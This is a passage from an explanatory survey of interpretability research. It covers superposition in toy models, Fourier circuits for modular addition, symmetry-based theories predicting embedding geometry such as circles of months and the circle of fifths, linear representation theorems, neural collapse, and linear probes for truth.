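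They also trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature occupies 2/5 of a dimension. As sparsity varied, the features clustered at a few such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

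Few findings in interpretability are this precise, and the experimenters could produce each shape on purpose by changing the data. But Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are "too elegant to be true" and partly peculiar to this model. Later work supports this. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, a toy model with a different loss packs its features into one large block instead of small polygons, and correlated features can form clusters and circles that resemble those in language models. The trade-off between representing more features and limiting interference seems to be much more general than the polygons.

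Elhage and colleagues found that correlations also affect which features share space. Training tends to place features that occur together at right angles, or side by side if there is too little room. With even less room, it merges them into a single direction. Features that never occur together tend to end up opposite each other. A sparse autoencoder latent that combines two features may therefore reflect a merge in the network itself rather than an error in the autoencoder.

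Experiments with the toy model also show that a neuron can respond to several unrelated properties without superposition. Many neurons in real networks respond this way, and researchers often take this as a sign of superposition. The survey describes experiments by Lecomte and others in which such neurons formed even though every feature could have had its own dimension. The random starting weights had put two features on the same neuron, and training left them there.

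Researchers can also test interpretability tools on toy models, because the true answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a toy model to check a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The correct result has one mechanism per feature, consisting of that feature's column of $W$.

### Computing with more features than neurons

A network also has to compute new features, and it is harder to show that it can do this in superposition. In their survey, Shi and colleagues follow a dispute over one experiment. In 2025 Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

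Bhagat and others rewrote the task algebraically and found that its target also mixed the features slightly. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. They could change which feature the network output by copying one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons.

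The first experiment therefore did not show what it seemed to show, although networks can learn to share neurons in this way under a different loss. Discovering this required knowing the exact target and being able to retrain the network. A similar mistake would be much harder to detect in a large language model.

### Why loss falls as models get wider

As language models grow, their prediction loss falls along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a close variant of the toy model to explain this pattern. They made some features more common than others, usually with the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They also controlled the amount of superposition through a training setting that either shrinks the directions or pushes them towards length 1.

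With little superposition, a network of width $m$ represents about the $m$ most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. How fast the loss falls as width increases then depends on the data. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, for example, the loss is proportional to $1/m^{0.5}$, so doubling the width reduces it by about 30%.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps. In a space with $m$ perpendicular axes, the squared inner products of a length-1 direction with the axes add up to 1 by Pythagoras, so they average $1/m$. Two random directions therefore have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Since the loss grows with the squared overlaps, it is also proportional to $1/m$, and doubling the width $m$ halves it. This held in the trained toy networks for many frequency distributions, but the loss fell faster than $1/m$ when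 frequencies fell off steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that converts the last activation into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. To the models' losses they fitted

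$$L=\frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}}+L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on width, such as the real unpredictability of text. The toy model predicts an exponent of 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. A calculation from published results on the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

This prediction could easily have failed, and it concerns networks that played no part in the toy experiments. It is still weak evidence that superposition causes the scaling law. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory that wider networks average out more noise, which also predicts $1/m$. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so the superposition explanation works only if the part of the loss that depends on depth falls at a similar rate. They measured overlap in the output matrix, not the layers in between. They also acknowledge that they have not rigorously solved the toy model.

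A stronger test would vary superposition in language models of the same width and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, a design that keeps vectors at length 1 and trains faster, but it also differs from ordinary transformers in other ways. They state a limit in advance, expecting a different kind of scaling to become important above about 70 billion parameters because developers seem to add mostly depth beyond that size.

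### Addition on a circle

Researchers have also trained small networks on tasks with a known solution and tried to work out what the networks do. The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a five-hour clock numbered 0 to 4, for example, 3 + 4 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on such sums. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new sums correctly, a behaviour known as grokking. The researchers worked out from the weights and activations that the networks place each number on a circle and add by rotating.

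On a clock with $P$ hours, the number $a$ gets the angle $2\pi k a/P$, where the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, together with a similar one for the sine, gives the position of $a+b$ from the positions of $a$ and $b$. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ with $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/P)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. For 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock, with $k = 1$, the scores are:

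| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-c$ | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Angle | 144° | 72° | 0° | 288° | 216° |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The correct answer, 2, has clearly the highest score. On a clock with 113 hours, a size researchers often use, the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. Networks widen the gap by adding up the scores for several frequencies. With $k = 1$ and $k = 40$, the correct answer gets a total of 2, while its neighbours get 0.998 − 0.608 = 0.39. Describing patterns as sums of waves is called Fourier analysis, so researchers speak of Fourier features.

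Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing individual frequencies and checking the effect on the network's answers. They also explained the timing of grokking. The rotation circuit grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumps later, when training removes those memorised answers. Measurements inside the network therefore show progress before test accuracy improves.

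Fourier features also appear outside transformers, for example in the recurrent networks studied in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025). Their form depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a few frequencies dominate in networks that learn modular addition, whereas networks that learn modular multiplication show a bias towards either sines or cosines. A progress measure that works for one operation may not work well for the other.

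### One task, several algorithms

A network can use the same circle but add in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On the five-hour clock, 3 and 4 add up to 2. They are at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 252°. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 72°, directly opposite. The midpoints of all pairs with this sum lie on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer.

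The method is less reliable for numbers that are far apart, because their midpoint lies close to the centre, where the lines meet. The midpoint of 3 and 4 is 0.81 from the centre, while the midpoint of 0 and 2 is only 0.31 from it. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once. Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and the transition between the two is sharp. Networks very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues mostly learned the Pizza, so a researcher who found a circle in the activations and assumed the Clock would often have been wrong about the computation.

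*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the question from clocks to groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as all the ways of rearranging five cards. Mathematicians can describe each operation with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. For a clock, the matrices are rotations. A group usually has several such descriptions, as a clock has several frequencies, and the paper argues that networks learn to use some of them. The paper could characterise the whole family of circuits that networks learn, but which of these circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. The finding is a conditional generalisation that predicts the kind of circuit the next training run will produce, but not the particular one.

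*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains networks trained on rearrangements differently. Its account relies on smaller groups inside the large one and on shifted copies of them, called cosets. On a six-hour clock, the even numbers form a smaller group and the odd numbers are its shifted copy. Whether two numbers are even or odd determines whether their sum is even or odd, which narrows down the answer without any matrices. Two groups of researchers therefore disagreed about which algorithm a tiny network had learned, even though they could see every weight and knew the task completely.

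*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings for addition. It argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a six-hour clock, for example, 5 + 5 = 4. The answer is even and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and 4 is the only number on the clock that fits both conditions. Each condition picks out a set of numbers called a coset. A 113-hour clock has no exact cosets of this kind because 113 is prime, but the numbers near the peaks of a wave form an approximate one, and several waves together leave a single candidate for the answer.

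The abstract account covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza alone, but it rules out less. According to the same paper, earlier studies found that simple networks without attention use about as many frequencies as the clock allows, whereas transformers use far fewer. Both patterns are compatible with an approximate remainder theorem, so someone who wants to predict the effect of removing one frequency still needs to know which kind of network they have.

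Theory explains some of this pattern. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites a proof that the Fourier solution gives the widest possible margin between the correct answer and its nearest rival. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that ordinary training reaches such a solution in two-layer networks through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start. This would explain why waves appear in every run while their frequencies vary with the seed. These results come closest to the explanation that physicists have for Hooke's law, but they apply to only one task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) notes that it remains hard to explain fully how transformers and large language models perform modular addition.

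### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these experiments used networks produced by some form of gradient descent. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that have the same output but came from very different processes. Their examples, which include a picture of a skull, come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites among 15 variants. A small network generates each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position.

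Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered design, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The trained network's picture looks identical to the evolved network's. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture too, and these pictures differ greatly between the networks. In the evolved network, the left–right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

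Changing the weights reveals the same contrast. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation unified and factored, meaning that each regularity is encoded once and separately, and the trained network's fractured and entangled. They found the same contrast for two other pictures, with networks that used only ReLUs, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. The last check makes it unlikely that they had looked at the trained network along the wrong axes.

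Picbreeder networks grew in size as they evolved, had no fixed target, and were selected by people who liked their images. Any of these could account for the difference, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Kumar and colleagues present the work as a position paper in a toy domain, and they do not claim that every use of gradient descent leads to a fractured network. Their evidence about language models is much more limited. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This could mean that the model has separate circuits for the same operation, but six answers from a 2020 model are not enough to establish that.

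Two of the same researchers, Lehman and Stanley (2026), later tested whether the difference affects how well a network retains the rest of a task when it is retrained on one part, in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their simplest example is the function $y = |x|$. One network, built by hand, has a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. If training on positive numbers changes the slope slightly, the negative side changes with it, and changing the slope back restores both. An ordinary trained network handles the two sides separately, and repeated retraining on one side gradually ruins the other. The Picbreeder networks also forgot much less than trained networks that drew the same pictures.

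According to Lehman and Stanley, the advantage holds only if the new data suit the way the network divides up the task and the change is small. A large change of slope can destroy even the hand-built network's unified organisation.

The skull result matters more for general laws than the forgetting result does. The two networks produce the same output for every input that makes up the picture, so no test of their output on those inputs could reveal that they represent the skull differently. Networks that can do the same task therefore need not represent it in the same way, even when the task is drawing a skull, so a law of representations has to specify how the network was produced. This is consistent with the evidence that language models trained in similar ways share features, but it is a reason to expect that finding to apply only to such models.

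### From small networks to large ones

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks simple enough to solve mathematically can teach researchers a great deal, as the exactly solvable hydrogen atom taught physicists. But they expect a successful theory of realistic networks to fail for many small or handcrafted ones. If they are right, a toy network can be an exception to a law that holds for large networks. The onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found may be an example, since only the smaller networks clearly depended on them.

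Resemblance between a small network and a large one is weak evidence that the same explanation applies to both. Language models place weekdays on a circle, and finding "two days from Monday" is addition modulo seven, so experiments on small networks trained to do modular addition helped researchers decide where to look. But those experiments did not reveal that the circle in Llama 3.1 8B is made of seven separate spokes.

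Following a result through networks of increasing size, as researchers did with induction heads, helps show whether it holds in large models. Measuring whether the large model meets the toy model's conditions also helps. For superposition, one condition is that features are sparse, which is difficult to check when nobody has a list of the features. A sparse autoencoder cannot test this, because it assumes sparsity to find the features. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using tokens, whose frequencies can be counted, but this approach covers only the output matrix.

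The best evidence comes from changing the same cause in both networks. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes an attempt to do this for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network answer wrongly. If superposition causes these errors, an attacker can exploit interference by nudging many overlapping features at once. Stevinson and others confirmed this in small classifiers. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They then narrowed one layer of image-recognition transformers trained on photographs. The narrower the layer, the more closely the attacks matched the pattern of interference.

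That is a correlation in the larger networks, and it relies on the directions of the final classifier rather than on features inside the network. Other attempts to extend the explanation have produced conflicting results. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that training against attacks reduced the number of features per dimension, as the theory predicts. Bereska and others counted features with sparse autoencoders and found that the number can rise as networks become more robust. The two groups measured the number of features differently, which may explain the conflict. Large networks have no known list of features against which to check either measure.

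## Theories that predict representations from training data

Researchers can count how often words appear together in text like a language model's training data. If those counts determine the shape of a representation, researchers can calculate the shape, then check the result against a network. Theories of this kind are the strongest candidates for laws of representation because they make specific predictions that a measurement could contradict.

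### From word counts to a circle of months

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived why language models represent months in a circle. Engels and colleagues had found this circle by grouping SAE latents.

The derivation starts with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other in a text, and let $P_iP_j$ be what that probability would be if words were scattered at random. The theory compares the two in a table with one row and one column for each word:

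$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The entry for two words is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −0.67 if they do so half as often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training word embeddings roughly amounts to finding the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales it. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and those with the largest eigenvalues matter most.

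The central assumption is a symmetry. The entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are as closely associated as August and October. Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Here is an invented one for the four seasons:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
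| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

It has four eigenvectors:

| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Multiplying the winter row by (1, 0, −1, 0), for example, gives 3 − 1 = 2. The other rows give 0, −2 and 0, so the result is (2, 0, −2, 0), twice the original list. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts the average embedding. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 contributes nothing. The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues remain, and after scaling they place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These four points are evenly spaced on a circle, in the order of the year.

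The equal pair is a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete one cycle per year. The eigenvectors of every circulant table are waves (Fourier modes), and the numbers in the table determine only how large each wave is. The two waves of a pair are equally large, so the shape is a circle rather than an ellipse. The slowest pair dominates here because neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. If the row were 3, 1, 2, 1 instead, the largest eigenvalue after the constant one would belong to (1, −1, 1, −1), which puts winter and summer at the same point.

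Twelve months allow more waves. In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, at a rate set by one constant, $\sigma$. When the words are numerous and evenly spaced, the wave that completes $n$ cycles per year has the size

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the second and third waves are 0.52 and 0.35 times as large as the first. The first wave makes the circle, and the second bends it into a saddle shape. Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the text, not from the embeddings they used it to predict.

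Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts that their embeddings form an open curve with ripples. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the year from an embedding. Waves of increasing frequency can add up to a straight line, and the probe's error should shrink at a calculable rate as it uses more waves.

### How the predictions fared

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The predicted curves matched the embeddings' curves for months, years from 1700 to 2020, and all 365 calendar dates. They then plotted activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B and found the same shapes for months and years. For the 48 contiguous US states, a table based only on the distances between them predicted Gemma's main patterns except the strongest, which separated states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, from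 the others. The researchers set that pattern aside.

The proof does not cover Gemma, which has many layers and learns from much more than pairs of words. However, Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, which is a reason to expect similar shapes in Gemma.

The exceptions mostly occur where the symmetry fails. "May" is also a verb, so its word embedding lies off the circle. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. In Gemma, "May" on its own stays out of place in every layer, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May" it moves back towards the circle from layer to layer. The theory explains why "May" is off the circle but not why it moves back. Its predictions for the absolute sizes of the waves are also usually wrong, though the relative sizes are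 about right.

In a further test, they set the table's entries for every pair of months to the chance level and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Their abstract describes this test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they did not change the text.

The circle remains because other words carry information about the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The deletion changed 144 entries in a table of 625 million, too few to disturb a pattern shared by so many words. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this with a much smaller table that contained only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any information about which months occur together. The months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal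 words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

The deletion test therefore counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which co-occurrences among the month names produce the circle. The revised version attributes the circle to the time of year, a hidden variable that affects many words at once and is much harder to remove from a text. Nobody in this work retrained a language model on altered text, so the evidence from interventions concerns only word embeddings.

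### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries. For example, the operations that shift every month by the same number of places form a group. Their theorem covers any finite group, and many continuous ones, whose operations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged. The embedding coordinates then come from the matrices that describe the group. The same matrices appear in small networks trained on group operations, but here the group comes from patterns in ordinary data rather than from the training task.

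They tested three families of words, measuring fit by the cosine similarity between predicted and observed positions:

| Family | Operations that roughly preserve the counts | Predicted shape | Fit in word embeddings | Fit in a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Shifting the calendar | Circles | 0.96 | |
| 24 major and minor chords | Moving all chords up or down, or inverting them | Two interleaved circles | 0.98 | 0.91 (ChordBERT) |
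| Stars and constellations | Rotating the sky | A globe, plus finer patterns | 0.55 | 0.92 (Mistral Large 2) |

The chords came from 371 chorales by Bach. Describing how often each pair of chords occurs together takes 300 numbers, but the symmetry reduces these to 19, which still account for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82%. The strongest wave places a chord that is $m$ semitones above C at $5m/12$ of a turn. G is seven semitones up, so it lands at 35/12 turns, one twelfth short of three full turns, which puts it next to C. Repeating this seven-semitone step gives the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to organise keys.

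Other researchers had already found the circle of fifths in chord embeddings in 2021, so here the theory explains a known result. The fit for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is also a weaker test than the fit for Bach, because the researchers estimated the theory's constants from ChordBERT's own activations.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and the theory makes a new prediction about this arrangement. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, their coordinates should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle. The three simplest harmonics give the sphere, and five finer ones should follow, then seven finer still. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations and found this order in five of the seven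 models. In Mistral Large 2, the fit for the second set of harmonics was 0.73, against 0.17 when they shuffled the objects.

It is less clear that word counts caused the pattern. The prompts were about closeness in the sky, so a model that had memorised star coordinates might produce the same arrangement. In a general sample of Wikipedia text, the counts for star names were unrelated to the stars' positions. Storan and colleagues therefore looked at 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the counts correlated with the true angles, a choice that favours the result they were testing for. Even so, the fit was only 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would raise the fit to the model's 0.92, and a large model could plausibly have been trained on that much.

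These theories do better on the five tests than anything found with probes or SAEs. They are precise, and they correctly predicted the harmonics in data that other researchers had collected for another purpose. Their limits are also unusually clear, because anyone can check whether a family of words has the symmetry before examining a network. By comparison, Merullo and colleagues found a co-occurrence threshold that predicts when a linear relation will form, but their finding doesn't explain the threshold's value.

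The theory is weakest on intervention. It also does not predict whether a model uses the shape. GPT-2, for example, has a circle of weekdays but mostly fails at weekday arithmetic. The theory's scope is narrow as well, because many families of words will lack a symmetry, as Storan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the last layer should be linear

Another group of theorems aims at a much wider class of concepts but applies to a single layer. A language model turns its last activation $\lambda$ into a probability for each word $y$, using a vector $\gamma(y)$ that it has learned for that word:

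$$P(y)\propto e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$$

The logarithm of the odds between two words is therefore linear in the activation. For "queen" against "king", it is $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. Suppose the word vectors are (1, 1) for "king", (1, 3) for "queen", (4, 0) for "man" and (4, 1) for "woman". The differences are (0, 2) and (0, 1), which are parallel, so the activation's component along (0, 1) determines the odds for both pairs. An activation of (0.5, 0.8) makes "queen" about 5 times as likely as "king" and "woman" about 2.2 times as likely as "man".

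In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) study how a model's representations differ between two words that differ only in one concept. They prove that if these differences are parallel across all such word pairs, a linear probe can measure the concept. They also prove that, under similar conditions, adding a vector can change the concept without changing concepts that can vary independently of it. Their theorems assume that the differences are parallel and do not derive this.

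In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why the differences become parallel. In their simplified model of language, each text fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Suppose the odds of female to male are the same for royal and ordinary words in every text that leaves gender open. Then the female-male difference for royal words and the one for ordinary words must have the same inner product with each of those texts' activations, so the two can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those activations.

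Real text rarely has such uniform odds, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument, based on gradient descent. When a text rules out one value of a concept, a model can bring the probability of the wrong words ever closer to zero only by making the inner products larger, so training keeps lengthening the differences. Known results about gradient descent imply that these differences all turn towards the one direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The proof covers only an isolated part of the problem of training a model.

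In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA 2 7B, changing a text from French to Spanish shifted the activation in a direction that matched French–Spanish word differences better than those for other concepts. The similarities were lower than in the simulations, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may not lie along a single direction.

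These results barely constrain angles because, as Park and colleagues point out, transforming all the word vectors with any invertible matrix and the activations with a matching one leaves every probability the same. They therefore chose a way of measuring angles that makes concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, perpendicular. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and others extended this approach to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite, and reported the predicted geometry for over 900 concepts. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same perpendicular directions and shapes appear almost everywhere, even where they should not, which would make them poor evidence for the theory.

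The bigger limitation is that the proofs cover only the last layer, because they depend on the formula that turns the last activation into probabilities. An activation from the middle of the network first passes through many non-linear layers, which could convert a curved representation into a straight one. The theorems therefore don't cover the linear relations that Merullo and colleagues studied, for example, which start from an activation in a middle layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to fill this gap by arguing that the parts of a transformer pass information through linear maps, so information that later parts need in many contexts should lie along fixed directions. Linear maps alone cannot guarantee this, because a non-linear probe also begins with a linear map and can still decode a curved representation.

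The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem relevant to universality. Under certain conditions, if several models give identical probabilities, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. Two models trained separately never match exactly, and the theorem does not establish how close they have to be for the result to hold.

### Regularities found without probes or SAEs

Simon and colleagues describe two other regularities that researchers found by measuring trained networks. The first, neural collapse, appears in networks that sort inputs into classes. Papyan and others reported in 2020 that, by the end of training, the last hidden layer's activations for each class gather tightly around their average. The averages form a regular simplex, the shape in which every point is equally far from every other, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. For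 $C$ classes, measured from their common centre, the cosine between any two averages is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

In a classifier that has undergone neural collapse, the centred class averages in the last layer are separated by equal angles, 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Later theory explains that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when training also slightly penalises large weights. The result is precise and its conditions are known, but it reveals little about concepts because it does not depend on what the classes are. In a fully collapsed network, "lion" is as far from "leopard" as it is from "truck", so any similarity between the two cats has to be found in earlier layers.

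Language models cannot reach this arrangement for their whole vocabulary. A regular simplex with one point for each of Gemma 2 2B's 256,000 tokens would need 255,999 dimensions, but the model's activations have only 2,304. Simon and colleagues mention a related pattern in large language models, in which each layer reduces a measure of prediction error by about the same factor.

The second regularity, the neural feature ansatz, concerns a network's first layer of weights, $W_1$ ("ansatz" is a term for an educated guess at the form of a solution). It relates these weights to the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which measures how much the output changes when each entry of the input $x$ changes slightly:

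$$W_1^\top W_1\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big]$$

For example, if the output depends only on the first of two inputs, the right-hand side is zero except in its top-left corner, so the weights on the second input should be near zero. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", but it often predicts the main directions of the weights very well, and similar rules hold in deeper layers. The rule has been only partially explained so far.

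This rule connects what a layer picks out with what affects the output, which a probe's accuracy does not do. However, both sides of the equation come from the same trained network, so one cannot use the rule to predict from the training data alone what the network will represent.

### Concepts without an obvious symmetry

Derivations from symmetry suit concepts that have many members in a known arrangement, such as times, places and musical pitches. Karkada and colleagues suggest colour, temperature and age as further candidates. They have no explanation yet for hierarchies, such as "dog" within "animal".

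Honesty is much harder to fit into this scheme. The last-layer theorems do not help, because they define a concept by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to specific pairs of words. *Beyond the Black Box* describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe separated true statements from false ones across many topics. To derive this result, a theory would need something in the training text to play the role that the calendar plays for months.

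Negation is one candidate, because it turns a true statement into a false one and back again, but the theory predicts nothing about a single statement and its negation. If swapping the two left the word counts unchanged, their table of counts would have two equal entries on the diagonal and two equal entries off it. Its eigenvectors would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which place the statements at opposite ends of a line, but any two points lie on a line. For the twelve months, the theory predicts one order around a circle out of almost 20 million possible orders.

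A useful prediction would have to connect many statements, for instance by implying that the difference between the representations of true and false statements is the same in geography as in chemistry. Korchinski and others derived constant differences of this kind for word pairs by assuming that a hidden yes-or-no variable, such as gender, affects word counts in much the same way whatever the other variables are. Applied to truth, this assumption would mean that false claims on every topic tend to appear near the same words, perhaps "myth", "hoax" or "debunked", just as the winter months all appear near "ski". Researchers could test this by counting how often such words appear near false claims on each topic. If it holds, the direction for truth should be weakest on topics where writers rarely correct mistakes.

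That would still be a theory of truth, not honesty, because a person can honestly say something false. A speaker's honesty depends on what they believe, which the surrounding text often leaves out. Stories and court reports describe people lying, so their word counts might give a model a representation of lying by others. But the honesty of the model's own answer depends on how that answer relates to what the model represents as true, and word counts in the training text do not record that relation.

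## Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders on new data and against simpler methods

A model could learn a direction for truth from text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who gets one capital city wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts, and only later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which helped it predict the tokens that followed.

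If language models acquire a truth direction in this way, a probe's accuracy shouldn't depend much on the topic of a statement. A probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry, on sentences that contain "not" and perhaps on sums.

### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used "true" to mean only that a factual statement is correct. They wrote simple statements about which cities are in which countries, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, and ran them through the LLaMA 2 models. Their preferred probe is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

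A probe could separate true from false statements by detecting how probable a text is, since true statements are usually more probable. Negated statements help to distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false on some datasets, especially where the false statements were more probable. The truth probes must therefore have detected something besides probability.

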